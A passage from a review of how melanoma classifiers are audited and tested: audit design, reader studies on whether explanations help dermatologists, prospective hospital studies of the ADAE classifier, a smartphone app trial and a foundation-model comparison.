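1. Write the rule for success before generating any images. Otherwise an auditor can choose the rule that the results happen to satisfy. Rahman and colleagues did this and reported the failure, although they wrote the rules for the matched controls after seeing it.
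2. Build classifiers with known answers, using matched images. Without them, a result that shows no dependence on ink could mean that the classifier ignores ink or that the audit can't detect it. Check the matching with labels from another source. Pairs that looked balanced according to one of Rahman and colleagues' labelling models differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations on another sign according to the other.
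3. Train a null group on shuffled labels. Without it, an auditor will mistake the ordinary response of any network to a large visual change for evidence about melanoma. If R null classifiers all respond less than the real one, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (R + 1). That is 0.053 for 18 classifiers, and reaching 0.01 would take 99.
4. Measure what else each change altered, using a model that did not supply the generator's labels. Skipping this could lead a developer to correct a classifier's response to pigmentation when the cause was a veil. A useful check is to repeat the analysis on only those images in which the intended sign changed most.
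5. Have at least two dermatologists describe the altered images without knowing the scores, with some unaltered pairs mixed in to show how often they report differences that aren't there. Without this step, "pigment network" means only what a labelling model calls a pigment network. The dermatologists can also notice things that no knob covers, as they did with the pink tint.
6. Confirm important findings on real photographs, with ink, a colour shift or some other direct edit. Rahman and colleagues' melanoma classifiers had AUCs of 0.870 to 0.913 on real images, but only 0.629 to 0.677 on generated ones. The generated lesions evidently lacked some of the evidence the classifiers normally use.

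DeGrave and colleagues had to train a new generator for each classifier, which required access to the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and colleagues could test dozens of classifiers with one generator, using only the classifiers' scores. A hospital considering a commercial product could test it this way without the manufacturer's cooperation, provided the product returned a score and not just a yes or no.

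### Repair, restriction or rejection

A finding justifies a repair when the cause is clear and the fix can be tested directly. The pink tint meets both conditions. A developer could standardise the colours of each photograph before classification, or vary them during training, and then repeat the colour-shift test. Cropping out ink is easier, though the evidence for it comes from 130 lesions and one classifier. A developer could also train the classifier to unlearn a labelled nuisance. Hair and skin texture are poorer candidates for repair, because the evidence about them comes only from generated images and removing them might discard real information about the patient.

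Restricting a classifier's use makes sense when staff can recognise the problem before taking the photograph. The skin-marking study recommends avoiding ink in images meant for a classifier, which takes a clinic almost no effort. ModelDerm's behaviour on dermoscopic images is a good reason to limit it to clinical photographs.

Skin tone is a more difficult case. Excluding patients with dark skin would protect them from faulty scores, but it would also deny them any benefit from the classifier. The audit can't show whether the classifier or the lighting is at fault, so the developer should test the classifier on enough real patients with dark skin before anyone uses it on them.

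An audit alone would justify rejecting a classifier if well-tested controls showed that it depended mainly on something outside the lesion and attempts to repair it had failed. This was not true of any of the five classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited, since pigment in the lesion was the most common difference between the altered images for all of them. The better reason to reject them is that none performed satisfactorily on 282 melanomas and look-alikes from the Diverse Dermatology Images set, the only test images known to be absent from every classifier's training data.

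An audit that finds no problems is not enough to approve a classifier either. DeGrave and colleagues' generators were unlikely to change a lesion's size, and three of Rahman and colleagues' seven knobs did not work, so these audits could have missed a dependence on size, streaks, or dots and globules.

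## Testing whether explanations improve doctors' decisions

A developer can audit a classifier to learn what it responds to in general, but a dermatologist has to decide whether to believe its output for a particular lesion. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps with that decision by running a reader study with clinicians, but few have done so. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) identifies 26 papers that applied explainable AI to skin cancer, only eight of which studied how people interact with the explanations.

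### Isolating the effect of an explanation

A reader study needs three conditions: the doctor alone, the doctor with the classifier's output, and the doctor with the output and its explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two. Summaries of the field can mix this with the effect of the output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies, but one of its examples is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% with "AI-assisted neurosurgical diagnosis" that included explanations, and the output alone might have produced the whole rise.

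If every doctor sees the explanations last, improvement from practice can look like a benefit of the explanations. A better design gives each doctor different images in each condition and rotates the order of the conditions between groups of doctors, so that practice helps all three conditions equally.

The test must also include enough images that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that is 85% accurate makes only two or three mistakes in 16 images, too few to show whether explanations mislead a doctor. Researchers can add more images that it gets wrong, provided they report results separately for right and wrong outputs and then weight them by the classifier's real accuracy.

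Researchers also need each doctor's unaided answer to the same image. A doctor who agrees with a wrong model output may have been misled by it, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. With the unaided answer, they can count how often she gives up a correct diagnosis for a wrong output (over-reliance) and how often she keeps a wrong diagnosis despite a correct output (under-reliance).

Accuracy, confidence and trust need separate scores, because a doctor can become more sure of her own diagnosis (confidence) or believe the classifier more (trust) without becoming more accurate. Studies that collect only opinions, such as the one in which three dermatologists rated Zheng and colleagues' written reports, don't show whether explanations improve doctors' decisions. Neither does *SketchXplain* (2026), which tested drawings of the ABCD signs in a qualitative study because non-specialists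 would need a lot of training before a timed test.

### An early comparison of four kinds of help

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to sort pigmented lesions into seven diagnoses. Each rater answered first without help and then with one of four aids. Three came from a neural network: a probability for each diagnosis, the probability that the lesion was malignant, or similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often earlier raters had chosen each diagnosis.

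In a study by Tschandl and colleagues, showing raters the network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Showing them a single probability or similar images did not improve it. A single probability could hardly be enough to choose among seven diagnoses, but similar images are a kind of explanation, and Listone and Murano later proposed the same kind of help for borderline lesions. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and opened fewer of the images as the study went on. Tschandl and colleagues note that a different way of retrieving or displaying cases might still work.

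They also tested what happens when the classifier fails. For 155 raters, they changed correct outputs so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. A median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and raters at every level of experience were susceptible. Tschandl and colleagues left open whether explanations would protect people from such errors.

### Naming the signs for 116 clinicians

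*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study in dermatology with all three conditions. Its classifier looked for signs from a list approved by dermatologists and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs. The explanation listed the signs, labeled the evidence for each as strong or weak, and outlined the part of the lesion that most influenced the prediction. The team chose outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that heat maps hid the lesion.

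The 116 clinicians who finished were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. Each saw 14 different lesions, seven melanomas and seven nevi, with one image repeated to check consistency. They diagnosed the lesions without the classifier in phase 1, with its output in phase 2, and with its output and an explanation in phase 3. The phases were at least two weeks apart and used the same images in the same order, but the researchers did not tell the clinicians this.

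Clinicians could also diagnose a lesion as a nevus but recommend removing it. The study's preprint, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), reports both their diagnoses and which lesions they would have removed.

| | Alone | With output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanomas diagnosed as melanoma | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
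| Nevi diagnosed as nevus | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas they would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi they would leave in place | 57.6% | 48.8% | 46.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | 6.66 | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 10) | not asked | 6.72 | 6.96 |

The model's output alone clearly improved clinicians' balanced accuracy, by 6.1 points. Adding explanations raised it by another 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 3 points for this effect, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with the explanations, 34 did worse and 30 stayed the same.

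The removal decisions matter more to patients. With the output alone, clinicians would have removed far more of the melanomas, but also more nevi. Adding the explanations did not change the share of melanomas removed, but clinicians would have removed about three more of every 100 nevi. The explanations therefore made these decisions slightly worse, though the difference may be noise.

Clinicians' confidence and trust rose significantly when they saw explanations. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12.25% and 17.52%, but the averages in the table rose by only about 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which overstates growth. If a clinician's rating goes from 2 to 4 on one lesion and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though her average rating is unchanged.

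Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the classifier's wrong outputs in phase 2 and 67.9% in phase 3. The increase was not significant (interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). These results give no evidence that explanations helped clinicians catch the classifier's errors, as they are supposed to.

Clinicians with more dermoscopy experience tended to gain more from explanations, although the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the output alone and got worse by the most when explanations were added. Perhaps a list of signs helps only people who can already recognise them.

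### The eye-tracking study

The same group later found a significant gain. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, recruited 76 dermatologists and gave each 16 dermoscopic images, eight of melanomas and eight of nevi. The study had no unaided phase. The dermatologists diagnosed the images with the classifier's output, then again at least two weeks later with the output and an explanation. A webcam or a dedicated device recorded where they looked.

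Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. One image counts for 6.25 points in a set of 16, so the gain amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 5 points. That interval includes uncertainty from the choice of dermatologists but leaves out uncertainty from the choice of lesions, and the study used only 48 images.

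The gain was 3.2 points among the 51 dermatologists tracked by webcam. It was 2.3 points among the 25 who used the dedicated device on site, which was not significant (p = 0.31). The two gains are similar, and a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance in a group of 25, so the on-site result neither confirms nor contradicts the webcam result.

The order of the phases is a bigger worry because every dermatologist saw the explanations second, on the same images in the same order. Chanda and colleagues cite radiology studies to argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But even if the dermatologists didn't remember the images, the first round could have helped them get used to the task, the screen and how the classifier behaves. Separating these effects from the benefit of the explanations would have required half of the dermatologists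 to start with the explanations.

The two studies may not conflict, since a true gain of one or two points fits both intervals. The researchers suggest three reasons why the later estimate was higher: the dermatologists did not have to rate their trust and confidence, they saw only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident, and the classifier was better (86.5% balanced accuracy on its internal test set, compared with 81%). All three are plausible, but practice is also a plausible reason, because explanations came last in both studies.

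Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined lesions more closely when they disagreed with the classifier. With only the classifier's output, they fixed their gaze on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7, so explanations did not reduce the effort of examining a lesion. Among cases in which the classifier was wrong, there was no significant difference between the two phases, but at the classifier's usual error rate, only about six or seven of the 48 lesions would have been such cases.

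### When the explanation is persuasive and wrong

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from nevi in 12 ordinary clinical photographs, half of them showing dark skin. They controlled how often the classifier was wrong, so that it misclassified two of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation: a heat map, similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a paragraph by the language model GPT-4V giving reasons for the prediction.

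The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when people saw the classifier's help.

| Help | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation that increased the gain from correct predictions also increased the loss from wrong ones, as one would expect if the explanations made the classifier more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. The language model had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the prediction alone, its paragraphs raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On those figures, they improve overall accuracy whenever the classifier is right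 more than about 58% of the time. But overall accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and someone persuaded by a fluent paragraph that a melanoma is harmless may never see a doctor. The differences in overall accuracy between the four groups were not significant, but the language model's extra loss on wrong predictions was.

The language model's task was to justify the classifier's prediction, whether or not it was correct. When the classifier misclassified one unusual nevus as melanoma, the language model's paragraph described the nevus's real asymmetry and uneven border as signs of melanoma. Few paragraphs contained invented signs, so checking them for false statements would not have helped much. Newer language models may write better paragraphs, but if they are given the same task, those paragraphs could also be more misleading.

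Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who seemed much harder to mislead. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw. The prediction alone helped them most, raising the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct by 25.8 percentage points. The language model's explanations raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference between the two was not significant.

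This is weaker evidence of resistance than it sounds. The physicians typed in diagnoses for rashes and other conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, rather than classifying melanomas. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

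Xu and colleagues call people deferential if they were right only on images that the classifier got right. Deferential lay people were less accurate than the others before seeing any help (65.8% versus 72.5%), and the researchers conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. The definition of deferential partly produces that result, because the classifier made only two wrong predictions. A person guessing at random would miss both a quarter of the time and count as deferential without ever following the classifier.

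### Showing the answer first, or keeping it back

In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, half of the participants gave an answer before seeing the classifier's. The other half saw the classifier's answer first, then reconsidered after the researchers hid it. Final accuracy was about the same with either order, both for lay people and for physicians.

Showing the answer first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 points higher on average, but not significantly so after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians who saw the language model's explanations, the share was 19 points higher. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so this difference is about four people. According to the abstract, showing the answer first also led to worse outcomes for both groups when the classifier was wrong.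 Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first, which is sensible and takes little effort, but these results don't show that it makes final diagnoses more accurate.

Committing to an answer first has a drawback, because people tend to stick with it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including the 2024 melanoma study. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their first answer only 34% of the time, but when the advice was wrong, they kept a correct first answer 80% of the time. Clinicians in the 2024 study showed the same pattern, with 73.2% balanced accuracy using explained output, compared with 81% for the classifier alone.

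Berger and colleagues suggest not showing the advice at all. A clinician and the classifier each diagnose the lesion independently, and if they disagree, a second clinician breaks the tie without seeing the classifier's answer. If clinicians are right with probability p, the classifier with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

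The terms cover three cases: the first clinician and the classifier are both right, only the clinician is right and the second clinician agrees with her, or only the classifier is right and the second clinician agrees with it. With p = 0.662 and q = 0.81 from the melanoma study, the result is about 80%.

When Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure with the clinicians' real unaided answers, it gained only 3 points over showing clinicians the output, while explanations gained nothing. Clinicians and classifiers presumably fail on some of the same lesions, as they did on Cino and colleagues' difficult images. The procedure also needs a second clinician for every disagreement, and disagreements made up 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. No clinic took part in the test. The procedure is still a useful benchmark, because a hospital considering paying for explanations should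 ask whether they do better than a second opinion.

### When trust is warranted

A doctor's trust in a classifier is warranted if she trusts it more on lesions it classifies correctly than on lesions it gets wrong. A good explanation should therefore raise her confidence when the classifier is right and lower it when it is wrong. The 2024 study found that average trust increased, but this doesn't show that doctors' confidence rose when the classifier was right or fell when it was wrong.

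Suppose a classifier is right on 10 of every 12 lesions, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and its explanation looks convincing in 90% of the cases it gets right. If the explanation looks convincing just as often when the classifier is wrong, it doesn't help the doctor judge the output, which still has an 83% chance of being right. If only 30% of explanations for wrong outputs look convincing, that chance rises to 94% after a convincing explanation and falls to 42% after an unconvincing one, which gives the doctor a reason to overrule the output. The explanations help because they look convincing more often when the classifier is right, so more fluent explanations that raised both figures to 95% would remove the benefit.

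The clinicians' ratings in 2024 showed little sign of such a gap. Their average trust was 7.55 for outputs they agreed with and 4.8 for outputs they disagreed with, so the ratings mostly reflected whether they agreed with the classifier. In phase 3 they could also see whether the classifier had strong evidence for any sign, and their average trust was 6.95 when it did and 6.96 when it did not. Their agreement with the classifier showed a similar pattern. The published figures imply that explanations raised agreement with right outputs by about 2 points and with wrong outputs by about 5, although the second figure is very uncertain.

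Xu and colleagues' results on confidence are more mixed. The language model's explanations raised the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy from 0.08 without any help to 0.49. Among lay people, the same kind of explanation weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the classifier was wrong. Evidence from other areas of medicine is hardly more reassuring. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence, and three of those 11 also linked reliance on the AI to over-reliance or similar biases.

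Doctors can judge an explanation best when they can check it. If the classifier reports grey patterns in an outlined area, a doctor can look there and see whether they are present. But when the 2024 classifier called a lesion a nevus, its most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like melanoma, which gives a doctor nothing specific to look for. Many clinicians did not accept it. For melanoma diagnoses, clinicians trusted the classifier more when its signs matched the ones they had picked themselves in phase 1. Agreement is some reason for trust, but a clinician and the classifier can make the same mistake, and explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning may make shared mistakes more convincing.

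### Latent factors have not had this test

No reader study appears to have shown clinicians a model's discovered latent factors, or traversals of them, and measured their diagnoses. The closest work is a survey in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (Metta, Beretta and colleagues, 2021). The paper trained an autoencoder with 256 latent factors on the ISIC 2019 images and used it to generate artificial lesions close to the one under examination. To help them choose between two diagnoses, participants saw two artificial lesions that the classifier gave the same diagnosis as the examined lesion and two that it gave a different one.

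In Metta and colleagues' survey, explanations raised trust and confidence, most clearly among experts and highly educated people. Experts also trusted the classifier less after it gave them wrong advice. That reaction is healthy, but it lowers trust in right and wrong outputs alike, so it doesn't help experts judge the classifier's advice on the next lesion. Metta and colleagues didn't name the factors or let participants adjust them one at a time, so the survey could not show whether a doctor would understand or use a "darkness" factor.

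Some evidence suggests that people can learn from looking inside a classifier, but it comes from teaching. Tschandl and colleagues noticed that their network's attention was unusually focused on the skin around actinic keratoses, which are growths caused by sun damage. They taught medical students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and the students' rate of correct diagnosis for pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. A latent factor that revealed an overlooked sign of melanoma could help in the same way, even if doctors never saw the factor while treating patients.

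Testing latent factors as an aid to diagnosis would take a larger study than either of the two by Chanda and colleagues. Judging by the spread of results in the eye-tracking study, detecting a 2-point gain over plain output would take about 180 dermatologists reading 16 images in each condition. The study would have to be larger still to show that the gain holds for new lesions and to measure what happens when the classifier is wrong. The explanations should also include some traversals of random directions. If these raised doctors' confidence as much as the real factors did, the increase would not be a reason to trust the classifier.

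## Testing and supervising a classifier on real patients

In a reader study, doctors diagnose images that someone else has chosen. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients as they come to the clinic and set the classifier's threshold before they know the diagnoses, which makes it harder to leave out cases that would spoil the result. Two prospective studies have tested ADAE ("All Data Are Ext"), the algorithm that won ISIC's 2020 challenge. ADAE combines 90 neural networks, 20 of which also use the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. It returns a score without interpretable factors, so the two studies show how an opaque classifier built from ISIC images performs in a clinic.

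### ADAE in eight German hospitals

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,910 lesions collected from 1,716 patients at eight university hospitals between 2021 and 2023. Dermatologists suspected melanoma in every lesion and removed them all, so a pathologist could diagnose each one. Before the operation, a dermatologist examined the patient, recorded a diagnosis and took six dermoscopic photographs from different angles. The classifier, ADAE, scored all six, and the researchers averaged the scores. They used one hospital's lesions to set a threshold that would catch at least 85% of melanomas, then tested it on the 1,571 lesions from the other seven.

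The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Melanomas flagged (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 479 (73.4%) | 760 (82.8%) | 78.1% |
| ADAE | 602 (92.2%) | 618 (67.3%) | 79.8% |
| Flag if either does | 623 (95.4%) | 545 (59.4%) | 77.4% |
| Flag only if both do | 458 (70.1%) | 833 (90.7%) | 80.4% |

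ADAE and the dermatologists did about equally well overall. The paper gives a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵ for the difference in balanced accuracy, but the researchers seem to have calculated it by comparing 1,000 resampled copies of the same data, and such a p-value shrinks as the number of copies grows. The 95% intervals overlap (77.9% to 81.4% for ADAE, 76.0% to 80.2% for the dermatologists). The kinds of error clearly differ, as ADAE found 123 more melanomas than the dermatologists but raised 142 more false alarms.

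Heinlein and colleagues suggest that a dermatologist and ADAE together could beat either one alone, because at least one of them was right on 95.4% of melanomas and 90.7% of other lesions. No simple rule achieves both figures. Flagging a lesion when either one does catches 95.4% of melanomas but clears far fewer harmless lesions. Flagging it only when both do clears 90.7% of harmless lesions but misses 195 melanomas. Doing better requires knowing which of the two to believe about a particular lesion.

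The dermatologists' sensitivity of 73.4% is based on their best guess at the diagnosis. They also removed the 174 melanomas they had guessed were something else, because they were still suspicious enough to operate. Using ADAE to decide which of these suspicious lesions to leave alone would avoid 618 needless operations but leave 51 melanomas in place, or one for every 12 needless operations avoided. The study provides no evidence about melanomas that no dermatologist suspected.

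When the researchers sorted ADAE's scores into five levels of confidence, the scores were a good guide to when it was right. On the 232 lesions in the top level, its balanced accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 92.8% for the dermatologists. On the 240 in the bottom level, it was 52.6%, hardly better than guessing, compared with 62.4% for the dermatologists. The dermatologists' confidence was also informative. ADAE beat them by 75.4% to 50.8% where they felt least sure, and they beat ADAE by 89.9% to 82.0% where they felt surest. An explanation built from interpretable factors would have to give a doctor information beyond these confidence levels.

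### ADAE in New York

The other study, PROVE-AI, differs usefully in that the dermatologists saw ADAE's result while the patient was still in the room. They estimated the chance of melanoma and chose a plan before seeing the result, then did both again after seeing it. Finally, they biopsied every lesion, whatever plan they had chosen.

The dermatologists' estimates had an AUC of 0.780 before they saw ADAE's result and 0.816 after (p = 0.042). ADAE itself reached 0.857, so seeing its result closed a little under half of the gap. Ranking the lesions by diameter gave an AUC of 0.758. The dermatologists initially put the chance of melanoma at 20% on average, when the true share was 16%. After they saw ADAE's result, their average estimate rose to 24%.

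After seeing the result, the dermatologists would have skipped the biopsy for 175 of the 603 lesions. Of these, 171 were harmless and four were invasive melanomas. One melanoma would have gone to short-term monitoring, one to testing with an adhesive skin patch, and two to routine follow-up. ADAE had flagged at least three of the four, since only three melanomas in the study scored below its threshold and the dermatologists chose to biopsy two of those anyway. All four were among one dermatologist's 26 melanomas.

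A good explanation might have changed that dermatologist's mind, but the study can't show whether it would. Everyone who saw the score also saw some indication of which parts of the image supported each diagnosis, so the effect of the explanation can't be separated from the effect of the score.

At the same threshold, ADAE's specificity also varied by doctor, from 0% to 45% among the five dermatologists who contributed most of the lesions. It flagged all 56 lesions from one dermatologist, 29 of which were melanomas. That doctor presumably biopsied only very suspicious lesions, which left few easy ones for a classifier to clear.

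### Size, body site and sun damage

DeGrave and colleagues had audited a smaller version of ADAE with altered images, but their generators rarely changed a lesion's size. The German study partly fills that gap with six size groups, three of which are in the table.

| Diameter | Lesions (melanomas) | ADAE: sensitivity, specificity | Dermatologists: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 mm | 387 (62) | 72.6%, 70.5% | 41.9%, 90.2% |
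| 9–12 mm | 313 (155) | 92.9%, 67.7% | 73.5%, 82.9% |
| Over 15 mm | 326 (239) | 96.2%, 43.7% | 85.8%, 59.8% |

Both ADAE and the dermatologists rated larger lesions as more suspicious, which is reasonable because 73% of lesions in the largest size group were melanomas, compared with 16% in the 3–6 mm group. But ADAE also ranked small lesions less accurately, with an AUC of 0.802 for lesions up to 6 mm and 0.917 for larger ones. Early diagnosis is meant to catch small melanomas, and the dermatologists misdiagnosed more than half of those between 3 and 6 mm. In New York, ADAE correctly classified 50% of harmless lesions up to 6 mm and 17% of larger ones.

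ADAE seems to use a shortcut for lesions on the palms and soles. It flagged 10 of 11 melanomas there but cleared only 7 of 18 other lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 14. In ISIC's 2019 training images, melanomas were an unusually large share of lesions on the palms and soles, and some of ADAE's networks receive the body site as an input. A network that scores lesions as more suspicious because of their site would produce this pattern, although 29 lesions are too few to prove that this is the cause.

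The effect of sun damage is harder to interpret. In PROVE-AI, the classifier cleared 60.3% of harmless lesions on undamaged skin and 33.3% of those surrounded by sun-damaged skin. Melanoma was about twice as common on the damaged skin (16.9% of lesions compared with 8.2%), so the surrounding skin gives some evidence about the patient. The classifier may be responding to that evidence, but harmless lesions on damaged skin may also look worse. Hiding the lesion and rerunning ADAE on the skin around it would help separate the two explanations.

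The two studies had opposite results for lesions without pigment. In Germany, ADAE flagged 37.5% of the unpigmented melanomas, apparently three of eight, while the dermatologists recognised 87.5%. In New York, ADAE flagged all 11 unpigmented lesions, only one of which was a melanoma.

### Whether doctors act differently

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn et al., March 2026) pooled 11 prospective studies of dermoscopy. The classifiers averaged 80.9% sensitivity and 75.6% specificity, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists, but the classifiers' sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Nine of the studies enrolled only lesions that were pigmented or already under suspicion, so they exclude most lesions seen in a clinic.

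In the three studies that compared classifiers and dermatologists directly, the classifiers correctly cleared more harmless lesions and caught about as many melanomas or fewer. In the German study, ADAE caught more melanomas than dermatologists but cleared fewer harmless lesions. The reviewers left that study out of the pool because Heinlein and colleagues had run the classifier after collecting the images. Developers' choice of threshold could account for much of the difference, so "higher sensitivity than dermatologists" partly reflects that choice.

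Only one of the 11 studies reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists working with a classifier. It tested Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial neural network that returns a malignancy score between 0 and 1, on 38 melanomas and 190 nevi. According to Allen and colleagues, 22 dermatologists examined the patients, recorded a probability of cancer and a plan, and could revise both after seeing the score. Their sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 91.9% and their specificity from 72.1% to 83.7%.

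After seeing the classifier's score, the dermatologists also planned fewer unnecessary operations, choosing to remove 84 nevi instead of 104, with no melanoma missed (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026, *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*). This is the best evidence so far that a classifier can improve decisions about real patients, and this classifier gave only a score. However, the dermatologists always saw the score second, so some of the gain could come from taking another look, and there were only 38 melanomas.

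Such evidence is rare. Ocker-Serger and colleagues searched for studies of artificial intelligence in skin cancer that measured anything beyond accuracy. They excluded 389 publications that reported only technical performance and found 33 studies, most of which measured things like confidence, workflow or acceptance. Only one of the 33, the Moleanalyzer Pro study, observed an effect on how doctors managed patients.

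### A randomised trial of a phone app

The SPOT trial randomised 19,009 adults in the Netherlands, in a 3:2 ratio, to free use of the SkinVision app or to usual care. SkinVision rates the risk of a lesion from an ordinary phone photograph. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* gives the one-year results, and MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* gives the melanoma figures.

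| Within 12 months | Offered the app | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| Insurance claim for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Mean cost per person | €63 | €47 |

For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more had a claim for a harmless lesion. About four more per 1,000 were recorded with skin cancer, but the interval runs from one fewer to nine more. The app group also had more operations. The melanoma rate was slightly lower in the app group, but the rates imply only about 30 cases there and 23 in the other group, so chance could easily produce or hide a difference.

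The app would probably have a larger effect on people who seldom think about their skin than the trial found. About 226,000 people received an invitation, and those who accepted were nearly three times as likely as the rest to have a cancer or precancer diagnosed. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, suspects that people in the control group went to their doctors because joining a skin cancer study had made them more alert. SkinVision helped to pay for the trial. In the next phase both groups get the app, so the comparison with usual care effectively ends after the first year.

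In SPOT, patients used an app on phone photographs, so the results may not apply to dermoscopy in a clinic. They do show why accuracy figures aren't enough to judge a classifier. The abstract cites four earlier studies in which the app caught between 57% and 87% of cancers, but no one could have predicted from those figures how many worried people with harmless moles would visit a doctor.

Trials in conditions closer to clinical practice are under way. FindATrial's *AI decision support for detecting skin cancer in primary care* describes a trial planned for 3,000 patients at about 30 primary care centres, half of which will use a tool called Dermalyser. In March, SkinVision (2026) announced a trial with the Mayo Clinic that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires before it will consider the app.

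### Newer models against 652 physicians

ADAE dates from 2020, and the classifiers in the pooled studies were all similar convolutional networks. Developers have since moved to foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024) reported that PanDerm, the best-known foundation model for skin, raised clinicians' accuracy on dermoscopic images by 11% and beat clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from photographs taken over time. The second result is interesting because many monitored melanomas show no conventional sign in a single photograph.

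An independent test in June 2026 produced less favourable results. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Thomas and colleagues, *JAMA Dermatology*, 2026) used 1,117 cases from an online training platform. The cases deliberately included rare and atypical tumours, and image quality varied. Each case had a dermoscopic image, an ordinary photograph and some details about the patient. The 652 physicians diagnosed cases in sets of 100, choosing among nine categories.

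| Reader or model | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Physicians, less than 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| Physicians, about 1 to 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians, more than 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 66.3% |

The abstract labels the 68.2% group "less than 3 years", but that group can't include the beginners, because the average for all physicians would then be higher. Using only the dermoscopic image, PanDerm matched physicians with three to ten years of experience and scored two points below the most experienced. The older network did worse than every group of physicians.

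The 15-point gap between the older network and PanDerm is much larger than the one to three points that Chanda and colleagues' explanations added to doctors' accuracy. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a clinic that can afford only one improvement would probably gain more from replacing an old classifier than from adding explanations to it.

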